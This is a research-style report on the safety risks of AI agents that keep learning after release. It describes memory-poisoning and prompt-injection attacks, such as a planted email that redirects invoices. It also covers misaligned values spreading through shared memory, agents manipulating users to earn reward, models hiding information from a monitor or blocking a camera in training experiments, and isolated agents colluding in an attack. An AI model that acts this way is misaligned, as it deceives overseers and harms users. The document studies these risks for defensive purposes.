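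Carrying information forward can also make a system safer. In May 2026 OpenAI described short safety notes that let ChatGPT connect warning signs in one conversation with a request in a later one. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI again gave no baselines. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes EchoSafe, a research system that adapts its safety decisions using a memory of past reflections. This is the best support for Silver and Sutton's hope, but using OpenAI's notes is very different from learning freely from a stream of experience. People decided in advance what the notes should record, a separate model writes them only for rare and serious cases, they expire after a limited time, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use them.

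Nobody seems to have run a fixed agent and a learning agent in the same changing environment for several months and counted the harm each one does, which would settle the disagreement. The studies of declining safety use environments that don't change, so a fixed agent can't become outdated in them. The reports of successful continual learning measure the number of rides and accepted suggestions, so a learning agent could become more dangerous without the results showing it.

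## How false or harmful lessons persist and spread

Harmless work can make an agent less careful. Agents also read false information and text from people who want to mislead them. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, document or web page, hoping an agent will obey them. Resetting the agent would clear the planted text, but an agent that learns continuously may store it, look it up weeks later and build on it.

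*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on this email leaks one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference can leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. Researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. An honest mistake, such as an outdated price list, can persist in the same way.

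The risk also grows over time. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking up a bad entry in each session. If it resets after each session, about one session in a thousand contains a bad entry. If it keeps everything, the chance that it holds at least one bad entry after n sessions is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 63% after a thousand sessions. Whether the entry does harm depends on what happens to it next.

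### From planted text to repeated action

A stored entry causes harm only if the agent writes it down, finds it again and acts on it:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each factor separately on six models. In 700 test cases, they planted a false claim about the user in an ordinary document, such as a news article or a legal filing. They then opened a new conversation without the document and checked whether the claim resurfaced.

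Most of the models stored the claims readily. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of those meant to change how it talks to the user and 91.5% of those meant to change how it uses its tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5% respectively. The surrounding software explains part of this gap, because GPT-5.5 stored fewer claims when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

Developers can try to block bad entries at this stage by adding a warning to the model's instructions. The best warning cut the first of these rates from 95% to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6, but an attack tuned against the warning raised it back to 64.6%. Claude and Gemini stored almost nothing in either case.

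A stored entry has no effect until the agent retrieves it, which gives an inspector time to find it, provided the inspector can tell that it is false. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which covers 20 models, reports that planted facts are corrected without intervention when they conflict with the model's own knowledge, while planted preferences and personas persist. This makes sense because a model's training covers the capital of Australia, but only its notes record whether a particular user likes to fly business class.

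In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the software retrieved the planted claim for at least 90% of requests related to it, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. An inspector who tests a poisoned agent on a random sample of tasks may therefore find nothing wrong.

Once the claim was in context, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks that involved tools. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, suggests this is because agents rarely examine stored knowledge as carefully as new outside input, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than most. An agent could catch a bad entry at this stage by asking the user before it takes any action with serious consequences.

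Across all stages, the attack succeeded on related requests in 41% to 74% of conversations and 3% to 66% of tool-using tasks, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each product stored the false memory in 24 of them. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't give a typical success rate.

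*MemoryDojo* follows a planted entry for longer. Its 93 basic test runs each contain 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The attacker adds text to one tool result during the first task and then does nothing more. The table shows how often the planted text got through each stage in five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Runs in which it was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Runs with at least one such task |
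|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the memory software. Mem0 extracts facts from a session and sometimes drops the planted text. Graphiti nearly always stores the text, but its search returns short facts that often omit it. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tuned the planted text to each system, the share of runs with at least one later success rose to between 30% and 71%.

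The last stage is reinforcement, in which the agent acts on an entry and records what it did, creating a second entry that supports the first. In about 40% of the tasks in which A-MEM retrieved the planted text, it retrieved at least one later copy. The test software leaves retrieved notes out of new records, so simple recopying can't explain this. Several notes that agree may look like an established rule, and deleting the original would leave the copies in place. Users can also reinforce an entry. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents repeated or assumed personal details about a user, and the user's replies strengthened the stored profile.

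A long harmless history offers some protection, because planted text has to compete with many other notes for retrieval. When the agent already had about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, it obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta, though it still obeyed at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora. Studies that start with an almost empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to an established agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier attack, whose reported success rates of over 70% came largely from idealised settings.

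### Spread between users and agents

Agents can also pick up bad memory entries from one another. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that planted memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries received through another agent or a tool did more damage than entries from the user.

Shared memory can cause errors even when every user is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital database agent with several users. One user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores this. Another user, who means the calendar year, then asks for the number of last year's patients and gets a wrong answer with no sign of an error. Across two hospital databases and a Slack workspace, such notes changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of later runs. The tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers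 chose later tasks that resembled the earlier ones, so the rate in a real office would be lower.

Yang, Li and colleagues also had a model clean each record before it entered the shared store. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% for Slack conversations, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the hospital databases, where the records included code. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents sometimes applied other people's preferences even though each stored preference carried its owner's name and the instructions gave priority to the current user.

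Some habits can spread in the same way as facts. *Memory Contagion* (2026) reports that a preference for long answers passed to later agents through a shared store, while a bias towards authority did not spread in 15 controlled runs.

Shared skill files may be riskier than shared notes. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared content planted in session context, memory and reusable skills, and found that agents were most vulnerable through skills. This is plausible because skills are meant to be followed, while an agent may treat a note as background information.

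Lessons spread furthest through pooled weight updates, such as Cursor's retraining of Composer, because every customer gets them without a search. No published experiment seems to have tracked a single bad lesson through such an update.

Agents can also persuade one another directly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. In one test, agents met in pairs and lost their context between sessions, so an idea could persist only in their files. An idea spreads exponentially when n × p is greater than 1, where n is the number of meetings an agent has and p is the fraction of those meetings in which it passes the idea on. At p = 16%, seven meetings are enough.

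Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and that a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Many ideas also lost their original content as they spread. One began as an argument for American dominance and became a document about the importance of x86 and Linux, which the agents ran on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, likewise found that agents may not become less safe by taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

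### Do influence-seeking values spread best?

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values inherently spread more easily than others. An AI that is well behaved overall might hold an odd value in a few contexts. Most such values give it no reason to leave messages for later copies, but a value about long-term influence does, because later copies that share the value will help advance it. Stored notes that carry such values should therefore become more common, and Mallen considers many of these values dangerous.

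Suppose, for example, that two values each appear in 100 of 100,000 sessions, and that the first leads the agent to write a note 1% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The store would end up with about one note on the first value and 50 on the second, even though tests before release would show the two as equally rare.

Mallen calls the risk speculative and says no clear examples exist. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They gave an agent a bad goal that it had no means to carry out, and let it write to memory. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, then read that memory in a setting where the bad action was possible. When the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the instructions described only the first agent's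 values, the second agent did so in 18% of runs, and without such instructions it never did. The researchers also ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In five of the eight cases where those sessions added many notes to the memory, the goal stayed almost fully effective throughout.

This shows that an agent can pass on a value without an outside attacker or an order to do so. It doesn't show how often bad values arise, because the researchers supplied them and searched for the prompts that worked best. It also doesn't directly test whether influence-seeking values spread better than others. In the values-only condition, the plainly harmful goals, including power-seeking, succeeded less often (14%) than the milder ones (22%), partly because the second agent could recognise them and refuse.

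Other safety researchers have doubts about the argument. In a small survey, one respondent said that this kind of spread already affects agents that don't learn continually, and another didn't see it as very different from other ways an agent's goals could change. The first is right, since agents already share code, files and messages, but the problem still needs attention. The second matters less in practice because the remedies differ. Giving each copy a separate memory would stop a value from spreading between copies, but wouldn't help if every copy picked up the same value from its own work.

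A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises a more serious objection. The commenter argues that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than selection during training, so if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, memory probably won't either. The commenter accepts that this argument is weaker if a developer works hard to prevent such values in training but ignores them after release. The results from Das, Tay and colleagues can't settle whether memory would produce bad values, because their agents started with them.

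### Easy to read, easy to copy

People and later agents can read a text memory, so they can add warnings to it, which nobody can do with a set of weights. In one of the most harmful scenarios that Das, Tay and colleagues studied, an agent in a later session recognised the stored instruction as malicious and added a warning, after which the goal stopped spreading.

Checks on stored text can still miss harmful content. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes toxic conversations whose summaries passed an automated filter and still led later agents towards toxic behaviour. When Das, Tay and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check every note before storage, the spread of plainly harmful goals fell from 48% to 14%, but the spread of milder goals, which can look like ordinary office policy, fell only from 68% to 40%.

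Text is also easy to copy. A memory file is small, and any model can read it, so a weak model can pass a bad goal to a stronger one. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents wrote their goals into ordinary files, and the goals still spread in 11% of runs. Weights are much harder to copy, because the files are huge and companies guard them. An agent also can't simply write a message into its weights. Redwood Research points out that when training relies on human feedback, people decide what to reinforce, so an agent would have to manipulate the training to use its weights as memory.

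For now, storing lessons as text still seems safer than storing them in the model's weights. A company can restrict who copies a text file, but it has no dependable way to read a lesson in the weights.

### Failing together

Copies of one model share faults because they share weights, but testers have a chance to find those faults before release. If the copies also share what they learn after release, many of them can acquire new faults at once.

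Suppose a company runs N agents, each with probability p of holding a certain bad lesson, and the correlation between any two agents is ρ. The average number of affected agents is Np whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

With 1,000 agents and p = 1%, an average of 10 agents are faulty. If the agents learn separately (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 3, so the company nearly always has a small number of faulty agents. If they all read one memory and respond identically (ρ = 1), the standard deviation is about 99, because there is a 99% chance that no agent is faulty and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

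Correlated errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another. If two agents each miss 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%. If they rely on the same false note, both may miss the same 10%. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that corrupt information in a shared store can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because every agent trusts the store.

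Agents can strongly influence one another once they have a shared channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages and files in July 2026, and that roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The shared messages only partly explain this, since many of these agents also faced similar impossible tasks, but METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

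Sharing also has advantages. A correction can spread as quickly as an error, and people are more likely to notice a fault in a thousand agents than in one. These advantages help most when the fault is visible and its first effects are reversible, and much less when the error is something like a wrong patient count that looks plausible.

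## What an agent optimises when its task has no end

An agent can learn a bad lesson by accident or from an attacker. It can also change for the worse because its objective rewards the change. In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to maximise some total of its rewards. When a task has no end, they have to decide how to total an endless series of rewards, and their choice determines how much reward the agent will give up now to get more later.

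### Three ways to add up reward

If a task ends at a known time T, the agent can maximise the plain sum of its rewards, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. In an endless stream that sum usually grows without limit, so developers can't use it to rank plans. They can instead discount the future, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as one now, where γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. Or they can have the agent maximise its average reward per step over the long run.

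Suppose an action loses the agent 10 points today and gains it 1 point on each later day. The table shows the action's value under each objective.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over an episode, 5 days left | r₀ + r₁ + … + r₅ | −10 + 5 = −5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | −10 + 9 = −1 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | −10 + 99 = +89 |
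| Average reward | (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows | +1 per day, whatever the initial cost |

The discounted values use the identity γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). The action breaks even when γ is 10/11, or about 0.91. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reverses the agent's decision, even though it looks like a technical adjustment.

Average reward is the extreme case. A single loss of 10 points, or of 10 million, averages out to zero per day over an endless future, while the gain of 1 point a day remains. Any finite loss is therefore worth accepting for a permanent improvement, however small it is and however long it takes to arrive.

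How far ahead an agent looks depends on both the discount factor γ and the length of a step. Its effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so an agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 100 days ahead if it acts once a day, but less than two hours ahead if it acts once a minute.

These formulas describe what training rewards, not how long an agent runs. A company can train a model on hour-long tasks and then sell it as an assistant that works all year. Cursor's Composer, for instance, gets most of its feedback within an hour. An agent has strong incentives to invest in the distant future mainly when developers train it on long-term results, as Silver and Sutton recommend.

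### A user who is easier to satisfy

If the reward for Silver and Sutton's health assistant is the user's satisfaction, the 10-point loss could be a hard week of training, after which the user feels a little better every day. It could also be an awkward week in which the assistant talks the user out of caring about fitness, after which the user is content with less. Both plans earn the same rewards, so the objective does not favour the first.

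*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging good habits, so it ends up supporting her fast-food routine. Alice really is satisfied at the end, though at the start she might have been horrified by this outcome.

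They write the reward as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person scores each moment as they feel at that moment, the agent maximises

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the world and a is the agent's action. The actions also change θ, so the agent can raise its total by serving the person better or by altering how the person scores it.

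In another of their examples, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one loses the system 100 points because Bob dislikes it, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. The system breaks even after two steps, so if the task lasts three or more, its best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states of mind, where the agent can cause a one-way switch from the first to the second. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon causes the switch. This is because, as in the 10-point example, the switch loses the agent a finite amount of reward, while the gain keeps accumulating.

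A short horizon doesn't always help, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but can lose the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Scoring everything by the user's original wishes is not enough either. That rule would hold Alice to a diet she had sensibly reconsidered, and it would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started out as one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious to be very useful. One of them lets the agent act only if the result is better than inaction by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, so in Bob's case the agent would do nothing.

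These examples are invented, with numbers chosen to make the point, so we can't use them to judge how strong the incentive is in a real product. They do show that measuring satisfaction better won't remove the incentive. A good coach changes people too, so somebody has to decide which changes count as help.

### Incentives that stay hidden

An objective can reward a behaviour that the agent never learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive hidden. They call an incentive revealed if the agent would learn the behaviour given enough ability and training. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable.

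Researchers tested for hidden incentives with a simple game in which an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should ignore the next turn and never cooperate, and ordinary learning algorithms behaved that way. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, even though their own training still ignored future reward. Copies that had cooperated on the previous turn scored higher on the current one, so the outer loop kept them.

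Companies routinely run outer loops. Suppose a firm trains its health assistant only on same-day reactions, but each quarter keeps whichever version has retained the most subscribers. Although each version has a horizon of one day, the whole process has a horizon of at least three months, so it can favour assistants that make people dependent on them, without anyone asking for this.

Agents can learn to cooperate even without the outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, also with γ = 0. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so when it cooperated, it credited the current move with a reward that the previous move had earned.

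In a simulated news service, the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, and readers' interests changed faster and further. In the simulation, recommendations changed readers' interests by design, so the experiment tested only whether the outer loop would increase the effect. The outer loop increased it only for recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so a test on a weak early version of a product could miss the problem.

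Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the agents among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in most of the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. It would also suit a personal assistant badly, since much of the assistant's value comes from staying with one person.

Some researchers doubt that agents pursue reward at all. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, and that the trained agent won't mainly value the reward itself. On this view, an assistant might acquire a habit of reassuring people without aiming to make them easier to please. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied behaved somewhat like this, repeating what had once earned a good rating. A habit is probably less dangerous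 than a goal because the agent won't invent new ways to serve it, but an assistant that dismisses a user's chest pains out of habit harms that user as much as one that does so in pursuit of a goal.

### Can feedback keep correcting the reward?

One fixed reward is a poor guide to what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for the health assistant, or use exam results for a Spanish tutor. The user gives occasional feedback, such as a satisfaction rating, which adjusts how the network selects and combines these signals.

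This creates two levels of optimisation. At the lower level the agent maximises the current reward, and at the upper level feedback changes the reward so that the user is happier with the results. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of learning and to correct any mismatch between the reward and what the user wants. On a podcast, Silver said that this kind of feedback could stop an AI from covering the world in paperclips, the outcome in an old thought experiment, but that an enormous amount of research remained to be done.

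Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, replied in April 2025 with *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that a powerful agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, one rewarded for sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. He also argues that adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate people into giving good feedback.

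Byrnes argues that the upper level doesn't help, because it only chooses among reward functions of this kind. If a powerful agent would do terrible things under every weighting the network could give to 100 signals, it makes no difference how cleverly the system chooses among them.

The argument depends heavily on the word "every". An assistant that can only send messages can't force anyone onto a treadmill, and for that assistant many mixtures of heart rate and sleep are probably good enough. Byrnes accepts part of this, and expects that for a while developers will still be able to correct bad behaviour by finding it and adjusting the reward. That method fails when an agent plans well enough to get around the adjustment by hiding its behaviour or copying itself elsewhere. The argument is about future agents that learn almost everything from reward. Byrnes excludes today's language models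 because they take most of their behaviour from human writing, so the argument has little force as a criticism of Dots or Muse.

A more modest objection, which applies sooner, is that feedback can correct the reward only while the user still minds what the agent is doing. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining a reward model at intervals may not help, because a person whose preferences have already changed may ask for more of the same. An assistant that has talked its user out of caring about fitness will get good ratings and cause no distress. An agent doesn't need superhuman planning to do this if its user is easily persuaded. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered people too much.

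Silver and Sutton rightly insist on physical measurements, which offer some protection. A user's resting heart rate, for example, won't fall just because the user has stopped worrying about it. But in their design the user's feedback determines how much the heart rate counts, so a contented user could gradually reduce its weight. It would be safer to let someone else, such as a doctor, set a minimum weight.

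One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers will have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that fakes its results is useless and progress would stall. Byrnes answered that people could withhold the reward until they had checked that a result was real. This would produce capable and profitable agents, but it wouldn't give them good motives or catch faults that nobody noticed. It would also slow learning when results take years to appear. For example, a health assistant that is rewarded only after its user has avoided heart disease would learn little for a decade or more.

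Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, but neither Sutton nor Silver seems to have published a longer technical answer. In a September 2025 speech, reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton said that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI and benefit from it. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't address how to design a reward function. Both men have since founded companies to build agents of this kind. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, as aiming for an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Sutton's company, Oak Lab, wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

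### Short horizons and human foresight

A team at Google DeepMind, where Silver then worked, took nearly the opposite approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed that agents should optimise only the immediate step while people judge its long-term value. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises

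r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected future rewards

while a MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out.

Suppose a doctor oversees the health assistant and thinks a hard week of training is worth 30 points in the long run. Recommending it then scores −10 + 30 = 20, so the assistant learns to recommend it. The doctor sees no value in talking the user out of caring about fitness, so that plan scores −10 + 0 = −10. This score leaves out the years afterwards in which the user would be easier to please.

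Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so its measured reward was high even though its programs were poor. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on tests it hadn't written.

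In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions hardly changed when the researchers altered the nationality on the form.

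The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first block, but an agent with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view and score twice. A MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

The result depended on where the approval came from. In one version of the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the score a frozen copy of the model got when it finished the task. The model began smuggling hints through tone again, because the frozen copy picked them up. This complicates the proposal of Silver and Sutton, who want rewards to come from measured consequences because human forecasts limit what an agent can discover.

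Farquhar and colleagues accept that limit as a drawback of the method. They mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose tricks developers can usually still detect and correct. A developer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over the next few steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the grid, longer horizons improved performance when the approval was unreliable but made the camera trick more likely. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and, with some regret, agrees with Silver and Sutton that really capable agents will probably need long-term goals.

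MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. A flattering reply earns approval immediately, so the assistant could still learn to flatter the doctor or the user. Developers need to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which is harder when a single step is a whole day's work.

MONA has further gaps for agents that learn from a stream. The outer loops that Krueger and colleagues studied can bring back a long horizon even when each agent's training is strictly short-sighted, so a company that used MONA and then picked versions by yearly revenue could undo much of the benefit. MONA also governs only how training changes the weights, so it wouldn't affect lessons that an agent stores in memory, as the refund agent did. Both language-model tests had only two steps per task, far fewer than a year of daily advice would involve.

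### When an agent thinks about its goals

An agent's aims could also change because it reasons about them. Language models already write out long chains of reasoning, sometimes about their own instructions. An agent with persistent memory can save a conclusion such as "my real purpose is to keep this user healthy" and start from it a month later.

Researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for one form this could take, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this too. Someone with ordinary moral views may decide that they all come down to reducing suffering, and so start to care about animals. A few people have followed the same principle to the conclusion that it would be best if nobody existed. A health assistant might come to see the rules "encourage exercise", "respect the user's choices" and "tell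 the truth" as ways of adding healthy years to the user's life. It would then have a reason to override the user's choices or lie whenever doing so would add more healthy years.

Those who expect reflection to change an agent's goals first point out that reflection is useful. An agent that plans well has to ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and it may come to ask the same about its main goal. Reflection also helps when instructions conflict or don't cover a situation their writers didn't foresee, which happens more often over a year than over an afternoon. Byrnes's June 2025 follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, discusses a stronger version of the argument. An agent may care both about outcomes and about how it acts, such as whether it keeps its promises. According to this argument, when these motives conflict and the agent reflects on them, it will follow those that concern only outcomes.

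On the other hand, an agent can think hard about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing, as most competent employees usually do. Developers can also train a model to treat its instructions as settled. Reflection may also lead an agent to guard its current goals against drift. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they foresee that it would change what they want. Such caution would be welcome in an agent with good goals, but the same agent might resist its developer's attempts to correct them.

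The experiments on goal drift don't help much here, because the drift Arike and colleagues measured seems to have come from agents imitating their own earlier actions. No one appears to have published a test in which agents review their goals repeatedly over months, store their conclusions, and then face situations where the old and new goals conflict.

The evidence so far is mostly opinion. The small survey of safety researchers that covered Mallen's argument also asked about reflection. Eight of nine respondents expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to do most of the world's jobs. The organisers called the survey low-effort, several respondents were anonymous, and a single changed answer would move the second result by 14 percentage points. Still,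 the results suggest that several people expect agents to reflect on their goals without significant drift. One respondent thought reflection was most likely where an agent's tendencies conflict or its goals give no clear answer, and less likely in an agent with a single overriding goal. If that is right, general-purpose assistants are the agents to watch most closely, because their developers give them dozens of principles and their users keep adding more.

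## Testing a system that keeps changing

A safety report describes an agent as it was when testers examined it. If the agent keeps learning after release, the report becomes less accurate, and its readers can't tell how quickly.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and can give only limited help with exploiting vulnerabilities. Six months later, both findings may be out of date. CodeBot has learned more about vulnerabilities from security researchers who discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. Many users have also objected to its refusals, saying they needed the code for security work. Most were telling the truth, so CodeBot has learned to comply when people object.

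The initiative says that such an evaluation has a half-life, which taken literally would mean that results expire at a steady rate. If each agent had a 2% chance per week of changing enough to invalidate its report, half the reports would be wrong after about 34 weeks. Nobody has measured such a rate, and it may not be steady. For example, the refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied deteriorated suddenly after a long stable period. The initiative wants regulators to state how long a result stays valid and what should trigger a retest. A trigger seems more useful than a date, because a new tool or a new kind of customer can change an agent more than an uneventful month does.

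Developers normally do their safety training and testing last, which gives them what safety researchers call the last-mover advantage. They lose this advantage if an agent keeps learning after release, because what it learns later can override that work.

Learning after release can also weaken safeguards other than refusals. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, from a model's training data, but an agent that keeps learning can acquire that knowledge later. A filter could screen what the agent reads, though a determined person could supply the material in small, innocent-looking pieces over several weeks.

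A developer that retrains an agent's weights can address unsafe changes by ending each round with more safety training and a test. Cursor, for example, tests every new version of Composer before release, about every five hours. A developer has no such opportunity with an agent's private memory, because the agent can write a note and act on it minutes later.

### What a clean record proves

A clean record over 3,000 independent episodes puts a model's failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Suppose a tester gives the same number of tasks to a learning agent, arranged as 30 streams of 100. The tester then has only 30 independent samples. If a fraction q of streams go wrong at some point, the chance of seeing 30 clean streams is

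(1 − q)^30

which equals 5% when q is about 9.5%. The tester can therefore conclude only that fewer than about one stream in ten goes wrong.

A model that fails independently on 0.1% of tasks would fail at least once in 9.5% of 100-task streams, but usually only once in each of those streams. A learning agent that goes wrong in a similar share of streams could fail many more tasks, because it may stay wrong. If it goes wrong from the first task in those streams, nearly 10% of all its tasks could fail, and 30 clean streams would not rule that out.

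Most agents probably fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem, in which people from one household give similar answers, by calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of tasks, m is the number in each stream, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same stream. The table applies the formula to 3,000 clean tasks in streams of 100 and approximates the upper bound as 3/n_eff.

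| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes the result about eleven times weaker. But a tester who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation between them, so they don't know which row applies.

The bounds also cover only the first 100 tasks in a stream. To show that fewer than 0.1% of streams go wrong within 100 tasks, the tester needs about 3,000 streams with no failures, or 300,000 tasks in total. The tester has to start again to learn about streams of 200 tasks.

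### The cost of testing again

Regular retesting is feasible when all customers use the same model, but it becomes much more expensive when each customer's agent has learned something different. Suppose a company has a million personalised agents and tests each one on 1,000 scenarios a week. At ten cents a run, those billion runs would cost $100 million a week, and a perfect score would still only show that an agent fails in less than about 0.3% of such scenarios.

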